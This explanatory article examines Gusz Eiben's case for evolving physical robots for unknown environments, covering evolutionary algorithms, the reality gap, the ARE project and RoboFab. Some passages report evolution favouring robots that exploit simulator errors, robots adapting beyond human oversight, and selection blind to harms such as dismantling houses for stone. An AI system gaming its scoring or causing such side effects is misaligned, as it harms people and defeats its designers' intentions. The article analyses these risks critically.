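# Gusz Eiben's case for evolving robots for unknown and remote environments

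## What does it mean to evolve a robot?

Evolutionary robotics uses an artificial version of natural selection to design robots. Researchers set up a population of candidate robots, a way to score them and a way to make new candidates from the better ones, then let the process run instead of designing the finished robot themselves. The field took shape in the 1990s, and researchers use it both to engineer robots and to study evolution in machines instead of animals.

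Gusz Eiben is a professor of computational intelligence at Vrije Universiteit Amsterdam and co-author, with Jim Smith, of the textbook *Introduction to Evolutionary Computing*. Since 2011 he has argued that robots should evolve as physical machines, not only in simulation, for use in places that no designer can know in advance. He helped lead the Autonomous Robot Evolution project (ARE), which aimed to build a system for evolving physical robots.

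### How an evolutionary algorithm works

An evolutionary algorithm is a search method that repeatedly keeps the better candidates in a population, then varies and recombines them. *From Evolutionary Computation to the Evolution of Things* (Eiben and Smith, 2015) explains that it works on two levels. The genotype is the coded specification of a candidate, and the phenotype is what the code specifies, in this case a robot. The algorithm selects among phenotypes, because only a robot can perform well or badly, but it makes changes to genotypes, because code is easy to cut up and change.

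*Real-World Evolution of Robot Morphologies* (Jelisavcic, De Carlo and colleagues, 2017) describes a small simulated experiment that shows the steps. The robots are built from three kinds of part: a core that holds the computer, plain bricks, and hinges with a motor inside. The genotype lists these parts as a tree with the core at its root. Up to four parts can attach to the core, up to three more to a brick, and one more to a hinge. If each side of the core has a hinge, a brick, a second hinge and a second brick attached in a chain, the robot has four legs and looks something like a spider. The genotype also describes the neural network that drives the motors, so it covers both the robot's body (its physical form, with sensors and motors) and its brain (the control software).

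The run starts with 15 random genotypes, from which the simulator constructs 15 robots on a flat, empty floor. Then it tests them by letting them move. A robot's fitness, the score that decides whether it gets to reproduce, is

f = v + 5s

where v is the length of the path the robot covered in the last 12 seconds and s is the straight-line distance between the two ends of that path. A robot that walks one metre straight ahead scores 6. One that walks a metre in a circle and ends where it began scores 1.

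Every 15 seconds the program selects two parents, each the best of four robots drawn at random. Recombination swaps a randomly chosen branch of one parent's tree for a branch of the other's, so a child might have three of the spider's legs and a piece of a different robot in place of the fourth. Mutation occasionally replaces a branch of the child's tree with a random new one. The simulator then builds the child and puts it among the others. Every 30 seconds the program removes the robots whose fitness is below 70 percent of the adult average, but always leaves at least eight. Jelisavcic and colleagues stopped each run after 100 births. Over 30 runs the median fitness rose quickly, although nobody had specified how a robot should walk.

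In most uses of evolutionary algorithms, the program can score a candidate directly, but a robot has to act before the program can score it. Eiben and Smith therefore add behaviour to the usual chain, which becomes genotype, phenotype, behaviour, fitness. Behaviour depends on the floor, the light, the starting position and whatever else is around, so the same robot can score well on one test and badly on the next.

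### Bodies, brains and simulators

How hard a robot is to control depends on its body. *Evolutionary robotics* (Doncieux, Bredeche and colleagues, 2015), an overview that Eiben co-wrote, compares two grippers that can both grasp an object. The Shadow hand, an artificial hand with 20 degrees of freedom (independent ways to move), is very hard to control. Cornell University's "jamming" gripper, an elastic bag of granules attached to a vacuum pump, has one degree of freedom and is easy to control. An engineer who chooses the body first therefore determines much of the control problem, and may make it harder than necessary. If body and brain evolve together, the search can find a better body that a simpler brain can control.

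Most researchers have nevertheless evolved only the brain. Alan Winfield, a roboticist at the University of the West of England and a co-author of Eiben's, wrote in Robohub's *The triangle of life* (2013) that the vast majority of work over some 20 years had evolved controllers for ready-made bodies. He knew of only a handful of projects that had evolved new physical bodies. Eiben's *Real-World Robot Evolution* (2021) likewise reports that few papers evolve bodies, and that almost all of those do so in simulation.

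The main obstacle to evolving robot bodies is practical. Researchers can load hundreds of software controllers in turn onto the same robot, but they have to build each new body. When John Long's group evolved the vertebrae of swimming robot fish, building a new generation by hand took days to weeks, and the team completed only a few experiments of a few generations each. Testing real robots also takes time and wears them out. Researchers who want to evolve bodies therefore usually run the evolution in a simulator and build only the winner. Hod Lipson and Jordan Pollack did this in their Golem project of 2000. They printed the structural parts of their fittest simulated crawlers and added motors. The machines moved across a flat surface, though they had no sensors.

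This compromise runs into the reality gap, the difference between how a robot behaves in simulation and how it behaves when built. Every simulator contains simplifications and errors, and an evolutionary algorithm tends to favor robots that exploit them, because it selects for high scores. Suppose simulated feet grip the floor better than real ones. Robots that rely on the false grip will score higher, and after some generations their descendants will fill the population. To address this, researchers have tried adding noise to the simulator, correcting it with measurements from real robots, and estimating where its predictions stop being reliable.

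Researchers can also skip the simulator and test every candidate in hardware. Several groups evolved controllers this way in the 1990s. In 2015 Brodbeck and colleagues did the same with bodies, using a robotic arm to stack and glue cubic modules into simple machines. Each machine's fitness was the distance it covered. The machines had no sensors and took commands from an external computer, and the system built and tested them one at a time.

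### From software to physical machines

Eiben wanted more than hardware tests. In *Evolution of Things*, Eiben, Ferreira and colleagues (2011) proposed taking the whole evolutionary process out of the computer, under four conditions. First, the individuals are physical objects. Second, they have a real birth and a real death, so reproduction adds an object and selection removes one. Third, fitness comes from survival in the environment, alone or together with performance on a task. Fourth, no central program runs the cycle, and each individual reproduces at its own time and with a partner it chooses.

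A year later, Eiben, Kernbach and Haasdijk (2012) developed the idea further in *Embodied artificial evolution*. They distinguished it from evolutionary design, in which an algorithm produces a blueprint for an object, such as a chair or an antenna, and someone builds it afterwards. In the evolution of things, making the object is part of the evolutionary process. Eiben and his colleagues also conceded that, strictly speaking, a system could count as embodied even if a central program controlled it, which leaves room for a person or an algorithm to pick the parents.

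In their 2012 paper, Eiben, Kernbach and Haasdijk distinguish weakly from strongly embodied evolution. Other researchers had already used "embodied evolution" for groups of real robots that exchange and evolve their control programs while their bodies stay the same. The 2012 paper calls this weakly embodied and reserves "strongly embodied" for systems in which the bodies evolve too. With fixed bodies, the experimenter cannot add robots to the population, and one bad controller can wreck the robot that tries it, as Eiben notes in *In Vivo Veritas* (2014). The same paper classifies work in the field by what evolves (controllers or bodies) and when it evolves (before deployment or during operation). Eiben put a question mark in the category for bodies that evolve during operation in the real world, because nobody had done it.

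In a 2015 review in *Nature*, Eiben and Smith presented physical evolution, in which the robots being tested and selected are real machines, as the next step for the field. The review describes two transitions. In the twentieth century, computer scientists carried evolution from living matter into software. Eiben and Smith expected 3D printing and smaller, more powerful robots to enable a second transition, from software into hardware. Machines would then continue to adapt after deployment instead of staying as engineers had designed them.

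### The Triangle of Life

Software can create a new individual by copying a few lines of code, but a physical system needs some way to build each robot, prepare it and put it to use. *The Triangle of Life* (Eiben, Bredeche and colleagues, 2013) set out a general plan for this, a robot life cycle with three stages: construction, infant learning and mature operation. The cycle runs from a robot's conception to the conception of its offspring, rather than from birth to death. The biological words are metaphors, and Winfield called the artificial processes "at best a crude analogue".

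Construction, which the authors also call birth or morphogenesis, begins when the system activates a new genotype and ends when the robot is complete. The genotype may describe the finished shape, in which case the builder stops once that shape exists. It may instead contain rules for growing a body, so the same genotype can produce different bodies in different circumstances. Eiben's 2021 paper calls this stage the hardest technical challenge of the three because it has to end in a fully working machine.

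The plan differs from others by adding an infancy, when the new robot learns to control its body. Reproduction shuffles the genotypes of two parents, and a recombined brain may not fit a recombined body. Two excellent walkers can have a child with six motors and a brain that sends useful signals to only four of them. Eiben and colleagues compare the new robot to a newborn calf, which has to learn to control its own legs. In *Real-World Robot Evolution*, Eiben gives another reason for learning, which is that the inherited brain is only one of many that could drive the new body, and probably not the best. Without learning, a good body could get a poor score because of the brain it inherited.

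During infancy, the body stays fixed while the robot tries one controller after another and keeps what works. The stage ends with a test chosen by the experimenter, which could be based on speed, energy collected, a low number of collisions or simply age. A robot that passes becomes fertile, and in later versions of the plan the system removes one that fails. Parts are expensive and robots take a long time to build, so it is better to weed out weak robots before they reproduce.

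A mature robot works, tries to survive and reproduces. It lives on after conceiving a child and may have several. The 2013 paper also called for mature robots to be able to repair themselves, because real hardware eventually breaks down. It described three ways to reproduce. Parents could send their genotypes to a central "birth clinic", one parent could take itself apart to provide the material, or robots could produce something like seeds or eggs. Eiben's group later settled on the clinic, partly for safety, because closing it stops reproduction.

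In 2013 all this was a plan. The paper's illustrations came from Symbrion, a European project on small robots that dock together into larger ones. Winfield called these illustrations "just fragments of the process".

### The Robot Baby and the EvoSphere

Eiben's group first joined the stages into one cycle in the Robot Baby project of 2016, which Jelisavcic and colleagues wrote up the following year. They started with two robots of their own design, a blue "spider" and a green "gecko", made from the same cores, bricks and hinges as in the simulated experiment. The colours served only to show which parent each part of the child came from. People assembled the robots, and printing and assembling each one took about a day.

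The robots then learned to walk in a carpeted pen of 2.2 by 3 metres. An overhead camera tracked them and supplied the score for each gait. After about 30 attempts, which took 20 to 30 minutes, they could cross the pen. A red light marked a mating area in one corner, far enough from the start that only a robot that had learned to walk could reach it. Once both robots had detected the light, they exchanged messages over the wireless network and sent their genotypes to a server. The server recombined and mutated the genotypes, and the team printed and assembled the child.

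The learning trials also gave a small demonstration of the reality gap, as the same learning method did significantly worse on the real spider and gecko than on the simulated ones. Jelisavcic and colleagues blamed the small arena, the weight of the robots' heads, and the motors, an average of 1.5 of which broke in each run.

One birth is not yet evolution, and the team did not claim it was. With only two robots there was no choice of mate, and there was no second generation of parents. The child inherited a body but hardly any of the brain. Newborn robots started with random controllers, and what the parents had learned did not pass into the genotype, so the child had to learn to move on its own. The project did show that the steps can be connected. The team estimated that with parts printed in advance it could make at least six robots a day, or about 100 in a month.

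Eiben calls a facility that houses the complete cycle the EvoSphere. It has one part for each stage. A fabricator, or birth clinic, builds robots from their genotypes, using 3D printers for the structure and a stock of ready-made motors, batteries, cameras and processors. A training facility, or nursery, puts the newborn robots through a set of learning tasks while cameras and external computers assess them. Robots that pass move to an arena, where they operate and send their genotypes back to the clinic under conditions the researchers set. Open Access Government's *Robot evolution* (2022), a commercial profile of the Amsterdam group, describes a first prototype of such a facility as work in progress. In the earlier Robot Baby project, a single pen served as both nursery and arena, and the clinic consisted of a printer and people who assembled the robots by hand.

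In *From R.U.R. to Robot Evolution* (2023), Nitschke and Eiben wrote that real robots still did not seem able to reproduce and evolve as of 2022. They called ARE the first large-scale project to attempt a fully working EvoSphere. ARE built its own fabricator, RoboFab.

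## Why does Eiben want to evolve robots for places their designers cannot know?

An EvoSphere would be far harder to build than an ordinary robot, so Eiben needs a reason to prefer evolution to design. He gives his fullest answer in *Real-World Robot Evolution*. His reasoning there comes down to four steps:

1. Conventional engineering can produce good robots for fairly simple, structured environments, provided that engineers know the conditions in advance and the conditions stay the same.
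2. Some environments are not like that. In a complex and unfamiliar place, nobody knows what kind of body would work best, or what kind of brain should drive it.
3. Evolution can find good designs without this knowledge. Natural evolution has produced suitable organisms for very different environments, and evolutionary algorithms have solved hard engineering problems for which no mathematical model existed.
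4. Evolution can keep adjusting bodies and brains when conditions change, whereas present-day machines adapt very little.

Eiben concludes that evolution is a promising way to develop robots for unknown and changing environments.

Eiben's main example is a robot for monitoring a remote rain forest. It could have legs, wheels or both. A small robot could slip through gaps in the vegetation, while a big, heavy one could crush whatever is in its way. These choices affect one another, since a heavy robot needs stronger motors and may sink into mud that a light one could cross. Each body also needs its own control software. Engineers have no established knowledge of which bodies suit a rain forest, and there are far too many possible designs to try them all.

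In an interview with Emil Rijcken, Eiben described a simulated experiment on how much a robot's body matters. His group combined 25 bodies with 25 brains and tested all 625 robots. Scores varied less among robots that shared a body than among robots that shared a brain, so in this system the body affected performance more than the brain did. Eiben cautioned that the answer can depend on the robot design and the environment. If the finding holds more widely, better software will often fail to make up for an unsuitable body.

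In *Learning Locomotion Skills in Evolvable Robots* (2020), Eiben, Lan, van Hooft and colleagues state that evolving robots "is not meant to replace classic engineering" in structured environments with known conditions. Eiben's usual example of such an environment is a warehouse.

### Designing without a model

Many design methods rely on a mathematical model that relates a design to its performance, so that an engineer can calculate which small change would improve it. But nobody has a formula that relates the length of a robot's legs to its progress through undergrowth. Performance may also change abruptly, for instance when a robot loses a leg, and the same robot may score differently from one trial to the next. An evolutionary algorithm can still work under these conditions because it needs only the scores.

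Eiben and Smith call evolutionary algorithms "assumption-free" for this reason, but they note that selection improves a population only if similar individuals tend to have similar fitness. They also note that, according to the No Free Lunch theorem, no search method is best for every problem. A method that uses knowledge of a particular problem will often do better, although it might take years to create. This fits Eiben's argument, since designers have little such knowledge about an unknown place.

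Eiben and Smith also report a less encouraging comparison on artificial test problems, in which conventional mathematical methods beat evolutionary ones when researchers allowed only a few tests, though the evolutionary methods did better when they allowed more. Physical evolution will usually be limited to few tests, because each new body has to be built. The evidence is mixed, however, because Eiben and Smith also cite industrial experience in which one family of evolutionary algorithms did best when tests were scarce.

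A search without human preconceptions can produce designs that people would not think of, which Eiben counts as a separate benefit. His example is an antenna for NASA's Space Technology 5 spacecraft, which Hornby, Lohn and Linden described in 2011. Experts normally need a lot of time to design such an antenna. The evolutionary algorithm used by Hornby and his colleagues generated and tested thousands of candidates, many with odd structures that an expert would be unlikely to draw. When the requirements changed, the algorithm could quickly adjust the design. One of the antennas flew on the spacecraft and became, according to Eiben and Smith, the first computer-evolved hardware in space.

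The antenna shows that evolution can find original designs that work. But it was an easier case than a rain-forest robot, because an antenna does not have to move or make decisions, and its designers knew what it had to do.

### Which places does Eiben have in mind?

The same motive recurs in Eiben's co-authored papers, though the places vary. Lan and colleagues write only of complex, unstructured environments with partly unknown and possibly changing conditions. *Towards autonomous robot evolution* (Eiben, Hart and colleagues, 2021) uses almost the same words. In *Real-World Robot Evolution*, Eiben adds seafloors, cave systems and space to the rain forest. *Robot Evolution: Ethical Concerns* (Eiben, Ellers and colleagues, 2021) adds ultra-deep mines and nuclear power plants, and nuclear clean-up was ARE's test case. Nitschke and Eiben give the longest list, which includes asteroid mining,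 search and rescue, disaster management and environmental monitoring.

Eiben's most recent book on the subject is *Robot Evolution: From Evolutionary Robotics to Physical AI* (2026), written with Karine Miras and Emma Hart. The publisher's description presents the long-term goal as machines that improve their bodies and brains "on the job", a phrase Eiben had used in 2021. It lists a chapter on environmental influences but names no particular places.

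Some of these places are dangerous or hard to reach but not unknown. People built the mines and nuclear plants, and may still have the plans. An unexplored cave is a better example of a place designers cannot know. The experimental conditions are also very different from those in the places that motivate the work. Lan and colleagues trained controllers in simulation, then had the spider and gecko robots and their child follow a target around a laboratory.

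### Second-order engineering

Eiben calls his approach second-order engineering. People build an evolutionary system that develops the robot, instead of developing the robot themselves as they would in first-order engineering. Eiben told Rijcken that people still have to define the language of the genotypes, the mutation and recombination operators, the fitness function, the conditions for reproduction and any learning methods.

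Some of these decisions require knowledge of the site. The robots in the Robot Baby project consisted of cores, bricks and hinges, so they could never have evolved wheels. To find out whether a rain-forest robot should have legs or wheels, the designers need a genotype that can describe both and a factory that can supply both. If the forest floods and nobody has provided a motor that works under water, the population may be unable to evolve a swimmer. Second-order engineers still need some knowledge of the site, but they can know less than ordinary engineers because they only have to include the right parts among many others.

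### Robot breeding and evolution on site

How much the designers need to know also depends on where the robots evolve. Eiben sorts evolving robot systems into four types by whether people take part in selection and in reproduction. He discusses the two extremes, Type 1 and Type 4.

Type 1 is robot breeding. People supervise the evolution, stop it when they have a good robot, and manufacture copies. For the rain forest, Eiben suggests breeding robots in a mock-up, for example in a garden, and then sending copies of the best one to the real forest.

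In a Type 4 system, a population reproduces and evolves where it works, without people. Eiben remarks that most applications "(ab)use" evolution as an optimizer that stops at a satisfactory answer, whereas real evolution is adaptation that never stops. A Type 4 system would also keep adapting.

His example of Type 4 is terraforming, which means making another planet habitable for people. He imagines an "evolutionary engine" that combines a factory with selection. The factory would either draw on a stock of processors, motors and cameras or turn the planet's soil and atmospheric gases into raw material for an advanced 3D printer. The environment would eliminate robots that cannot operate on the planet, without anyone having to program this. To make the robots useful as well, their designers would give them a "basic instinct" to choose partners that perform well at the task. Over generations,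 the robots should become better suited to both the planet and the job. In the interview with Rijcken, Eiben described a more gradual plan, in which the colony first evolves until it can survive for a long time and only then takes up human tasks such as building houses.

Nitschke and Eiben describe a similar system, a mobile factory that people could drop into a remote and hostile place. Its users give it a goal, such as finding traces of water. The factory prints a generation of robots, lets them explore, and scores each one's performance. Then it recycles the whole generation and combines the designs and parts of the best robots to make the next. The cycle continues until the power runs out or the robots are perfectly adapted.

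Robot breeding is better suited to the rain forest than to another planet. The mock-up has to resemble the site in every way that affects the robots, such as the size of the gaps in the vegetation and the softness of the ground. A garden with firm soil might favor heavy robots that would sink in the real forest. This is the same reality gap that arises with simulators.

The breeders therefore need to know a lot about the site, but not which robot suits it. A team could copy a patch of forest from photographs and soil measurements without knowing whether legs or wheels would work there. This is an advantage in complex places that people can observe. The drawback is that the body is fixed once production starts, so the robots in the forest can then change only through learning.

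Breeding robots in a copy of their destination will not help if nobody can describe the place well enough to copy it, so the robots have to evolve on site. Eiben's case for evolving robots for truly unknown places therefore depends on Type 4, which nobody has built.

### Survival and usefulness

Eiben's appeal to nature raises a further problem, because his robots have a job to do. Lan and colleagues make the appeal most plainly, arguing that since evolution has filled "practically all possible environmental niches on Earth" with life, an artificial version could plausibly yield specialized robots "for various environments and tasks". The evidence from nature does not support the claim about tasks, because organisms succeed by surviving and reproducing, and nobody has given them a task. The history of life is some evidence that evolution could produce robots able to keep operating on a seafloor,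 but it does not show that those robots would map it.

Eiben admits that the analogy may sound like wishful thinking, and the profile of his group in Open Access Government calls it "a working hypothesis". The analogy is even weaker for other planets. Species on Earth usually spread into a new habitat from a neighboring one where their ancestors could already live, but the first robots on another planet would have no such ancestors.

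Farming is a better precedent for evolving useful robots because, as Eiben and Smith point out, people have bred plants and animals for their own purposes for thousands of years. But farmers choose the parents, as people do in Type 1. On Eiben's terraformed planet, the robots have to choose their own partners, using preferences programmed into them.

Eiben, Ellers and colleagues warn that relying on the features of individual robots in an evolving population is risky, because those features can change. If the preference for useful partners were part of the genotype, mutations could weaken it, and less choosy robots might have more offspring. The designers could keep the preference out of the genotype, or have the factory do the scoring, as Nitschke and Eiben propose.

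Even then, evolution would reward only what the designers had decided to measure. Eiben, Ellers and colleagues imagine robots that take houses apart for the stones or cut up car tires for the rubber, because selection is "blind" to consequences outside the task. A designer who knows the site can foresee some of these side effects and penalize them in the fitness score, but this is much harder in an unknown place.

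### Do evolving robots adapt to their surroundings?

Researchers have tested a more modest claim, mostly in simulation, that evolving robots adapt to the ground they move on. Miras, Ferrante and Eiben reported in 2020 that different environments can lead robot populations to develop different traits. In *Lamarckian Inheritance Improves Robot Evolution in Dynamic Environments* (2024), Luo, Miras and colleagues changed the terrain while the robots were evolving.

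The simulated robots had up to ten modules and had to pass through two target points within 60 seconds. Each run lasted 30 generations, and in each generation a population of 50 produced 25 children. The program tested 280 controllers on each child before keeping or discarding it. Some populations stayed on flat or rugged ground throughout, while others switched between the two either twice or five times.

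Luo and colleagues wanted to know whether robots benefit from inheriting what their parents learned, which is called Lamarckian inheritance. Most biologists reject it as an account of natural evolution, but it is easy to program. Each robot's genotype stored its brain as a table with an entry for every position a joint could occupy. After a robot learned to move, the program copied the learned values back into the table, and the robot's children started from those values even if their bodies were different. Robots in the comparison group, which the researchers call Darwinian, also learned but did not pass on what they learned.

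The Lamarckian populations did better in all six settings. In the hardest one, which began on rugged ground and switched five times, they were about 33 percent fitter at the end. When flat ground became rugged, their fitness dropped suddenly but recovered in the next generation. In the Darwinian populations, it kept falling for another generation or two and did not recover easily. The robots' bodies also differed between environments. On permanently rugged ground, the best robot under either method was snake-like and rolled. Where the ground started rugged and then changed, the best robots looked like spiders.

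Luo and colleagues then built four of the best robots to measure how well designs evolved in simulation worked in reality. They tested each robot ten times on flat ground and ten on rugged ground. Because battery capacity was limited, they kept each test to 24 seconds and moved the targets closer. The Lamarckian robots' fitness was about 35 percent lower than in simulation, and the Darwinian robots' was about 47 percent lower. The robot that did best on both surfaces was a Lamarckian one whose ancestors had started on rugged ground and been through five switches. This is only one robot, but its result suggests that breeders who cannot copy a site exactly might benefit from varying the mock-up.

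These populations alternated between two surfaces, and from the second switch onward they returned to one their ancestors had already encountered, so none of them faced an unknown place. Recovery within one generation would also be slow with real machines, because it would take 25 new bodies and 7,000 one-minute trials.

What a parent has learned can also be wrong for its children. In earlier computer models, Lamarckian inheritance seemed to lose its advantage when the environment changed rapidly. To explain the conflicting results, de Bruin, Glette and Ellefsen (2026), in *Lamarckian Inheritance in Dynamic Environments*, ran experiments with simulated soft robots. The robots were flat bodies of 5 to 25 cells, some of which could stretch and shrink. Each population had 100 robots and evolved for 100 generations, and each robot had 50 attempts to learn to move.

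On rugged ground that changed at random every generation, Lamarckian inheritance still helped, probably because a gait that works on one rough surface also works on another. The researchers then put the robots on flat ground and reversed the required direction of travel every generation. Children that inherited their parents' gait tended to go the wrong way, and the Darwinian populations did better. When the robots had a sensor that indicated the right direction, the Lamarckian populations did better again. De Bruin and colleagues conclude that Lamarckian inheritance does worse only when the changes require conflicting behavior and the robots cannot predict them.

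At a remote site, the robots would need a sensor for whichever change mattered, and their designers might not know which one that would be. Reversing the direction of travel also required only new behavior. De Bruin and colleagues leave changes that require new bodies to future work, but the need for new bodies is why Eiben wants to evolve robots instead of just retraining them. Neither De Bruin's team nor Luo's compared the evolved robots with one an engineer had designed for the same ground.

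## What did the Autonomous Robot Evolution project build and find?

After the Robot Baby project, Eiben lacked the funding for the next step, a population of robots that choose partners and breed. VU Magazine (2018) reported that Britain's Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council had given him and his British colleagues more than two million euros for this work. The project ran from August 2018 to December 2022, according to Edinburgh Napier University's project page, *Autonomous Robot Evolution*.

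Five researchers led ARE: Andy Tyrrell and Jon Timmis at York, Emma Hart at Edinburgh Napier, Alan Winfield at the University of the West of England in Bristol, and Eiben in Amsterdam. In Robohub's *Autonomous robot evolution* (2018), Winfield wrote that they had been seeking support for about five years. Bristol was to build the physical facility, York the evolutionary algorithms and the simulator, and Edinburgh Napier the software linking the two. Winfield described the aim as evolving robots "for unknown or extreme environments". The team also promised a facility in which a colony of robots could reproduce, evolve and perform tasks set by its users.

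### A nuclear plant and a distant planet

The team chose a disused nuclear power plant as its first use case. Britain has a dozen or so plants waiting for demolition, some from the 1950s. According to an interview with Eiben in Communications of the ACM, nobody knows exactly what they look like inside, and a robot might encounter collapsed walls, puddles of oil and loose cables. An engineer therefore cannot say in advance which body would work best. Sending people in is also dangerous and expensive.

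Eiben said in the same interview that, for the final test, the team would send an evolved robot into a mock-up of a nuclear plant filled with junk. The robot would measure the temperature and bring back a sample of the junk. VU Magazine reported an earlier version of the plan, in which robots no larger than a football would map and clean up a radiation-free "nuclear cave". Both versions count as robot breeding because people would build a copy of the site and evolve robots in it.

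Hart presented the project to the public with a more distant goal. Her 2021 article in The Conversation begins with robots that travel ahead of human settlers to make another planet habitable and adapt there "far away from human oversight", which would require autonomous on-site evolution (Type 4). She also named nuclear clean-up as the first major use. Winfield likewise suggested to Digital Trends that people could land robot factories on a planet instead of finished robots. Matt Hale, who was building ARE's factory, told the same reporter that a fully autonomous system for evolving robots to do a real-world task was "several decades away".

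### How RoboFab makes a robot

ARE's factory, RoboFab, 3D-prints a plastic skeleton for each robot and clips ready-made modules, called "organs", onto it. The organs provide the motors, sensors and electronics, which ordinary 3D printers cannot produce. When the team has finished with a robot, it can reuse the organs in another.

Every robot has one head organ, which holds a battery and a small Raspberry Pi computer. Evolution determines how many other organs the robot has and where they go. The options are wheels, motorized joints for legs, free-rolling caster balls, and a sensor organ that measures distances and detects infrared light.

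Angus, Buchanan and colleagues (2023), in *Practical hardware for evolvable robots*, describe how RoboFab turns a design into a machine:

1. A 3D printer makes the skeleton.
2. A robot arm pushes the head organ into the skeleton while the skeleton is still stuck to the printer. It then uses the head as a handle to pull the skeleton free.
3. The arm places the robot on a stand that holds it during assembly.
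4. The arm collects the other organs from a storage bank and clips them to the skeleton.
5. The arm pulls a coiled cable out of each organ and plugs it into the head. The cables have headphone plugs, which fit at any rotation and have tapered tips that tolerate slight misalignment.
6. The robot receives its control software over a wireless link.

The first demonstrator, from 2019, automated only some of this. In *The ARE Robot Fabricator*, Hale, Buchanan and colleagues report that people still carried the skeleton from the printer to the arm and attached the wheels by hand.

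The finished RoboFab automated all six steps, but the arm works blind. It has no camera, so it reaches for each organ where the organ ought to be and cannot tell when something has gone wrong. Buchanan, Le Goff and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Unified Framework for Software-Hardware Integration in Evolutionary Robotics*, counted how often this worked in 20 assemblies:

| Outcome | Robots | Cause |
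|---|---|---|
| Success | 11 | |
| Gripping fault | 4 | The arm failed to grasp an organ that a person had put in the wrong position |
| Cable fault | 3 | A plug did not connect properly with its socket |
| Assembly stand fault | 1 | Not specified |
| Communication fault | 1 | A message between the computer and the gripper was interrupted |

Brodbeck's earlier system, which glued cubes together, built much simpler robots with a 95 percent success rate. Buchanan and colleagues expect that a camera would prevent some of RoboFab's failures. Each step depends on the one before, so a single mistake can cause a series of others. They therefore conclude that for the near future "a human needs to be part of the loop".

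When assembly succeeds, the arm attaches the organs and cables in 3 to 6 minutes. Printing the skeleton takes much longer, 4 hours and 3 minutes on average, and the printer then needs about 25 minutes to cool before the arm can remove the skeleton. Buchanan and colleagues estimate that a laboratory running RoboFab during working hours could make about ten robots a week. Letting the skeleton evolve into almost any shape slows production, since a robot made only of ready-made modules needs no printing.

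### Crossing simulated and physical robots

Physical evolution has few candidates to choose from at ten robots a week, so ARE ran evolution in a simulator and in the real world at the same time, using the same genetic code for both. A physical robot could mate with a simulated one, and the team could build the child in either world or in both. Hart describes this mating as a union of a virtual "mother" and a physical "father".

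The simulator and the physical tests were meant to make up for each other's weaknesses. Hale and colleagues expected to simulate hundreds of generations in the time it took to test one physical robot. The physical tests would favor genes that worked in reality, and their results would be given more weight because there would be so few of them. A program called the Ecosystem Manager would choose which robots to breed and which to move between the virtual and physical worlds. The team also planned to correct the simulator using measurements from the real robots.

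In 2024, Buchanan and colleagues reported a simpler experiment that alternated between simulation and physical testing instead of running them together. The program copied a successful physical robot's genotype into the simulator and mutated it, without mating physical and simulated robots at this step.

### Four generations of physical robots

Each round began with ten separate simulated populations. Each started with 25 robots and could produce 50 in total, which gave 500 designs. The program selected five, favoring robots with high fitness and unusual bodies, and the team built them.

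The robots had to explore a square arena about two metres wide. Barriers divided it into a cross-shaped layout, and the floor was made of 64 tiles with small gaps and ridges between them. A robot started in one corner, and its fitness was the share of the tiles it visited.

The team tested each physical robot by first running the controller from the simulator ten times. It then tried 80 slightly different controllers, a search that corresponds to infant learning in the Triangle of Life. Finally, it ran the best of these another ten times and took the average as the robot's fitness.

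The program then ranked the five robots by fitness and by "evolvability", which measures how much a robot's body changes when its genotype mutates. The top robot supplied the ancestors for four of the next ten simulated populations, the second for three, the third for two, the fourth for one and the fifth for none. The team evolved 20 physical robots in four rounds.

With the controllers they brought from the simulator, second-generation robots did significantly better than the first generation, but the third generation did worse than the second. Buchanan and colleagues suggest that evolution in the simulator may have moved toward designs that worked poorly in reality. They add that these robots may have been good learners. The selection method could have encouraged this because it ranked robots by their scores after the controller search, so a robot that started badly but improved a lot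 could still have many descendants.

Buchanan and colleagues also ranked the robots within each generation and compared those of the same rank across generations. They report an upward trend at every rank, from best to worst. These are the same scores from before the controller search, which dropped in the third generation, so the trend presumably describes the run as a whole and not every step.

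This is weak evidence that the physical tests improved the robots. Buchanan and colleagues call the results preliminary and ask for more generations and a second task. They report only one run, with five robots per generation, and no comparison run that kept the physical results from influencing the next generation. The simulated robots had also evolved in a model of the arena used for the physical tests, and a team would not have such a model of an unexplored cave.

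### Why wheels and legs transferred differently

A separate comparison shows the reality gap more clearly. Buchanan and colleagues took six evolved robots with different combinations of organs. In simulation the six performed almost equally well, each visiting 14 to 18 of the 64 tiles. The team then built the robots and tested them much as before, this time trying 100 new controllers on each.

With their original controllers, the legged robots did better on average than the wheeled ones, though their scores varied more. Legs coped better with the uneven floor, where the wheeled robots got caught on the edges of the tiles in test after test. All six robots improved after the controller search, and the wheeled robots seemed to improve most.

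The size of the reality gap therefore depends on the body. Researchers can measure and correct for the gap in a single fixed body, but an evolving population keeps producing new bodies with new gaps. The result also supports Eiben's case for an infancy stage, since every robot improved by learning in the real arena. This learning takes time, however, because each new robot needs dozens of tests before researchers know how good it is.

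The comparison also shows that the timing of selection can change which robots are selected. According to Buchanan and colleagues, a program that scored these robots before learning would probably choose legs, while one that scored them afterwards would be more likely to choose wheels. Eiben's rain-forest example leaves the choice between legs and wheels to evolution, but here a decision about the test procedure could determine the result.

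### The robots that evolution could not reach

A factory can make only some of the robot bodies that a genotype can describe and a simulator can test. Angus and colleagues call the full set the evolvable phenotype space and the set that can be made the viable phenotype space. They found that ARE's hardware made the viable space much smaller than they had expected, and they describe their paper as "not a presentation of a successful system for others to replicate".

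Space on the printer was one limit. The printing area was 280 millimetres square, and the base for the head organ took up about 130 millimetres in the middle, leaving 75 millimetres on each side for everything else. The robot arm attached organs from above, so the space over each organ had to stay empty. Steep overhangs could not be printed without supports that a person would have to remove.

The printer also builds each skeleton upward from a flat plate, so every robot had a flat underside. Evolution could not add features such as ridges or runners there, although the underside largely determines how well a ground robot moves over rough terrain.

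Electrical power was another limit. If too much current flows through a cable, the voltage at the far end drops and the electronics there reset. ARE's cables lost about one volt for every ampere, and the system could afford to lose two volts. In a leg with two joints, current for the inner joint passes through one cable, while current for the outer joint passes through two. A leg therefore had to satisfy

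I₁ + 2I₂ ≤ 2

where I₁ and I₂ are the currents, in amperes, that the inner and outer motors draw. At full strength each motor could draw 1.25 amperes, which would bring the total to 3.75. If the inner motor ran at full strength, the outer one could have only about 0.37 amperes.

The team added circuits that limit each motor's current, which made legs possible but weakened them. A robot could have at most four load-bearing legs, with two joints each. Longer chains of joints were impossible, which ruled out snake-like robots such as the one that did best on rugged ground in Luo and colleagues' simulations.

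Some of these limits came from the project's ambitions. The team hoped the robots would one day run unattended and recharge themselves, which would have been harder to do safely with lithium batteries. It therefore chose a nickel-metal hydride battery, which supplied barely enough voltage. Angus and colleagues concluded that "designing for ambitious goals can end up being detrimental to achieving realistic ones".

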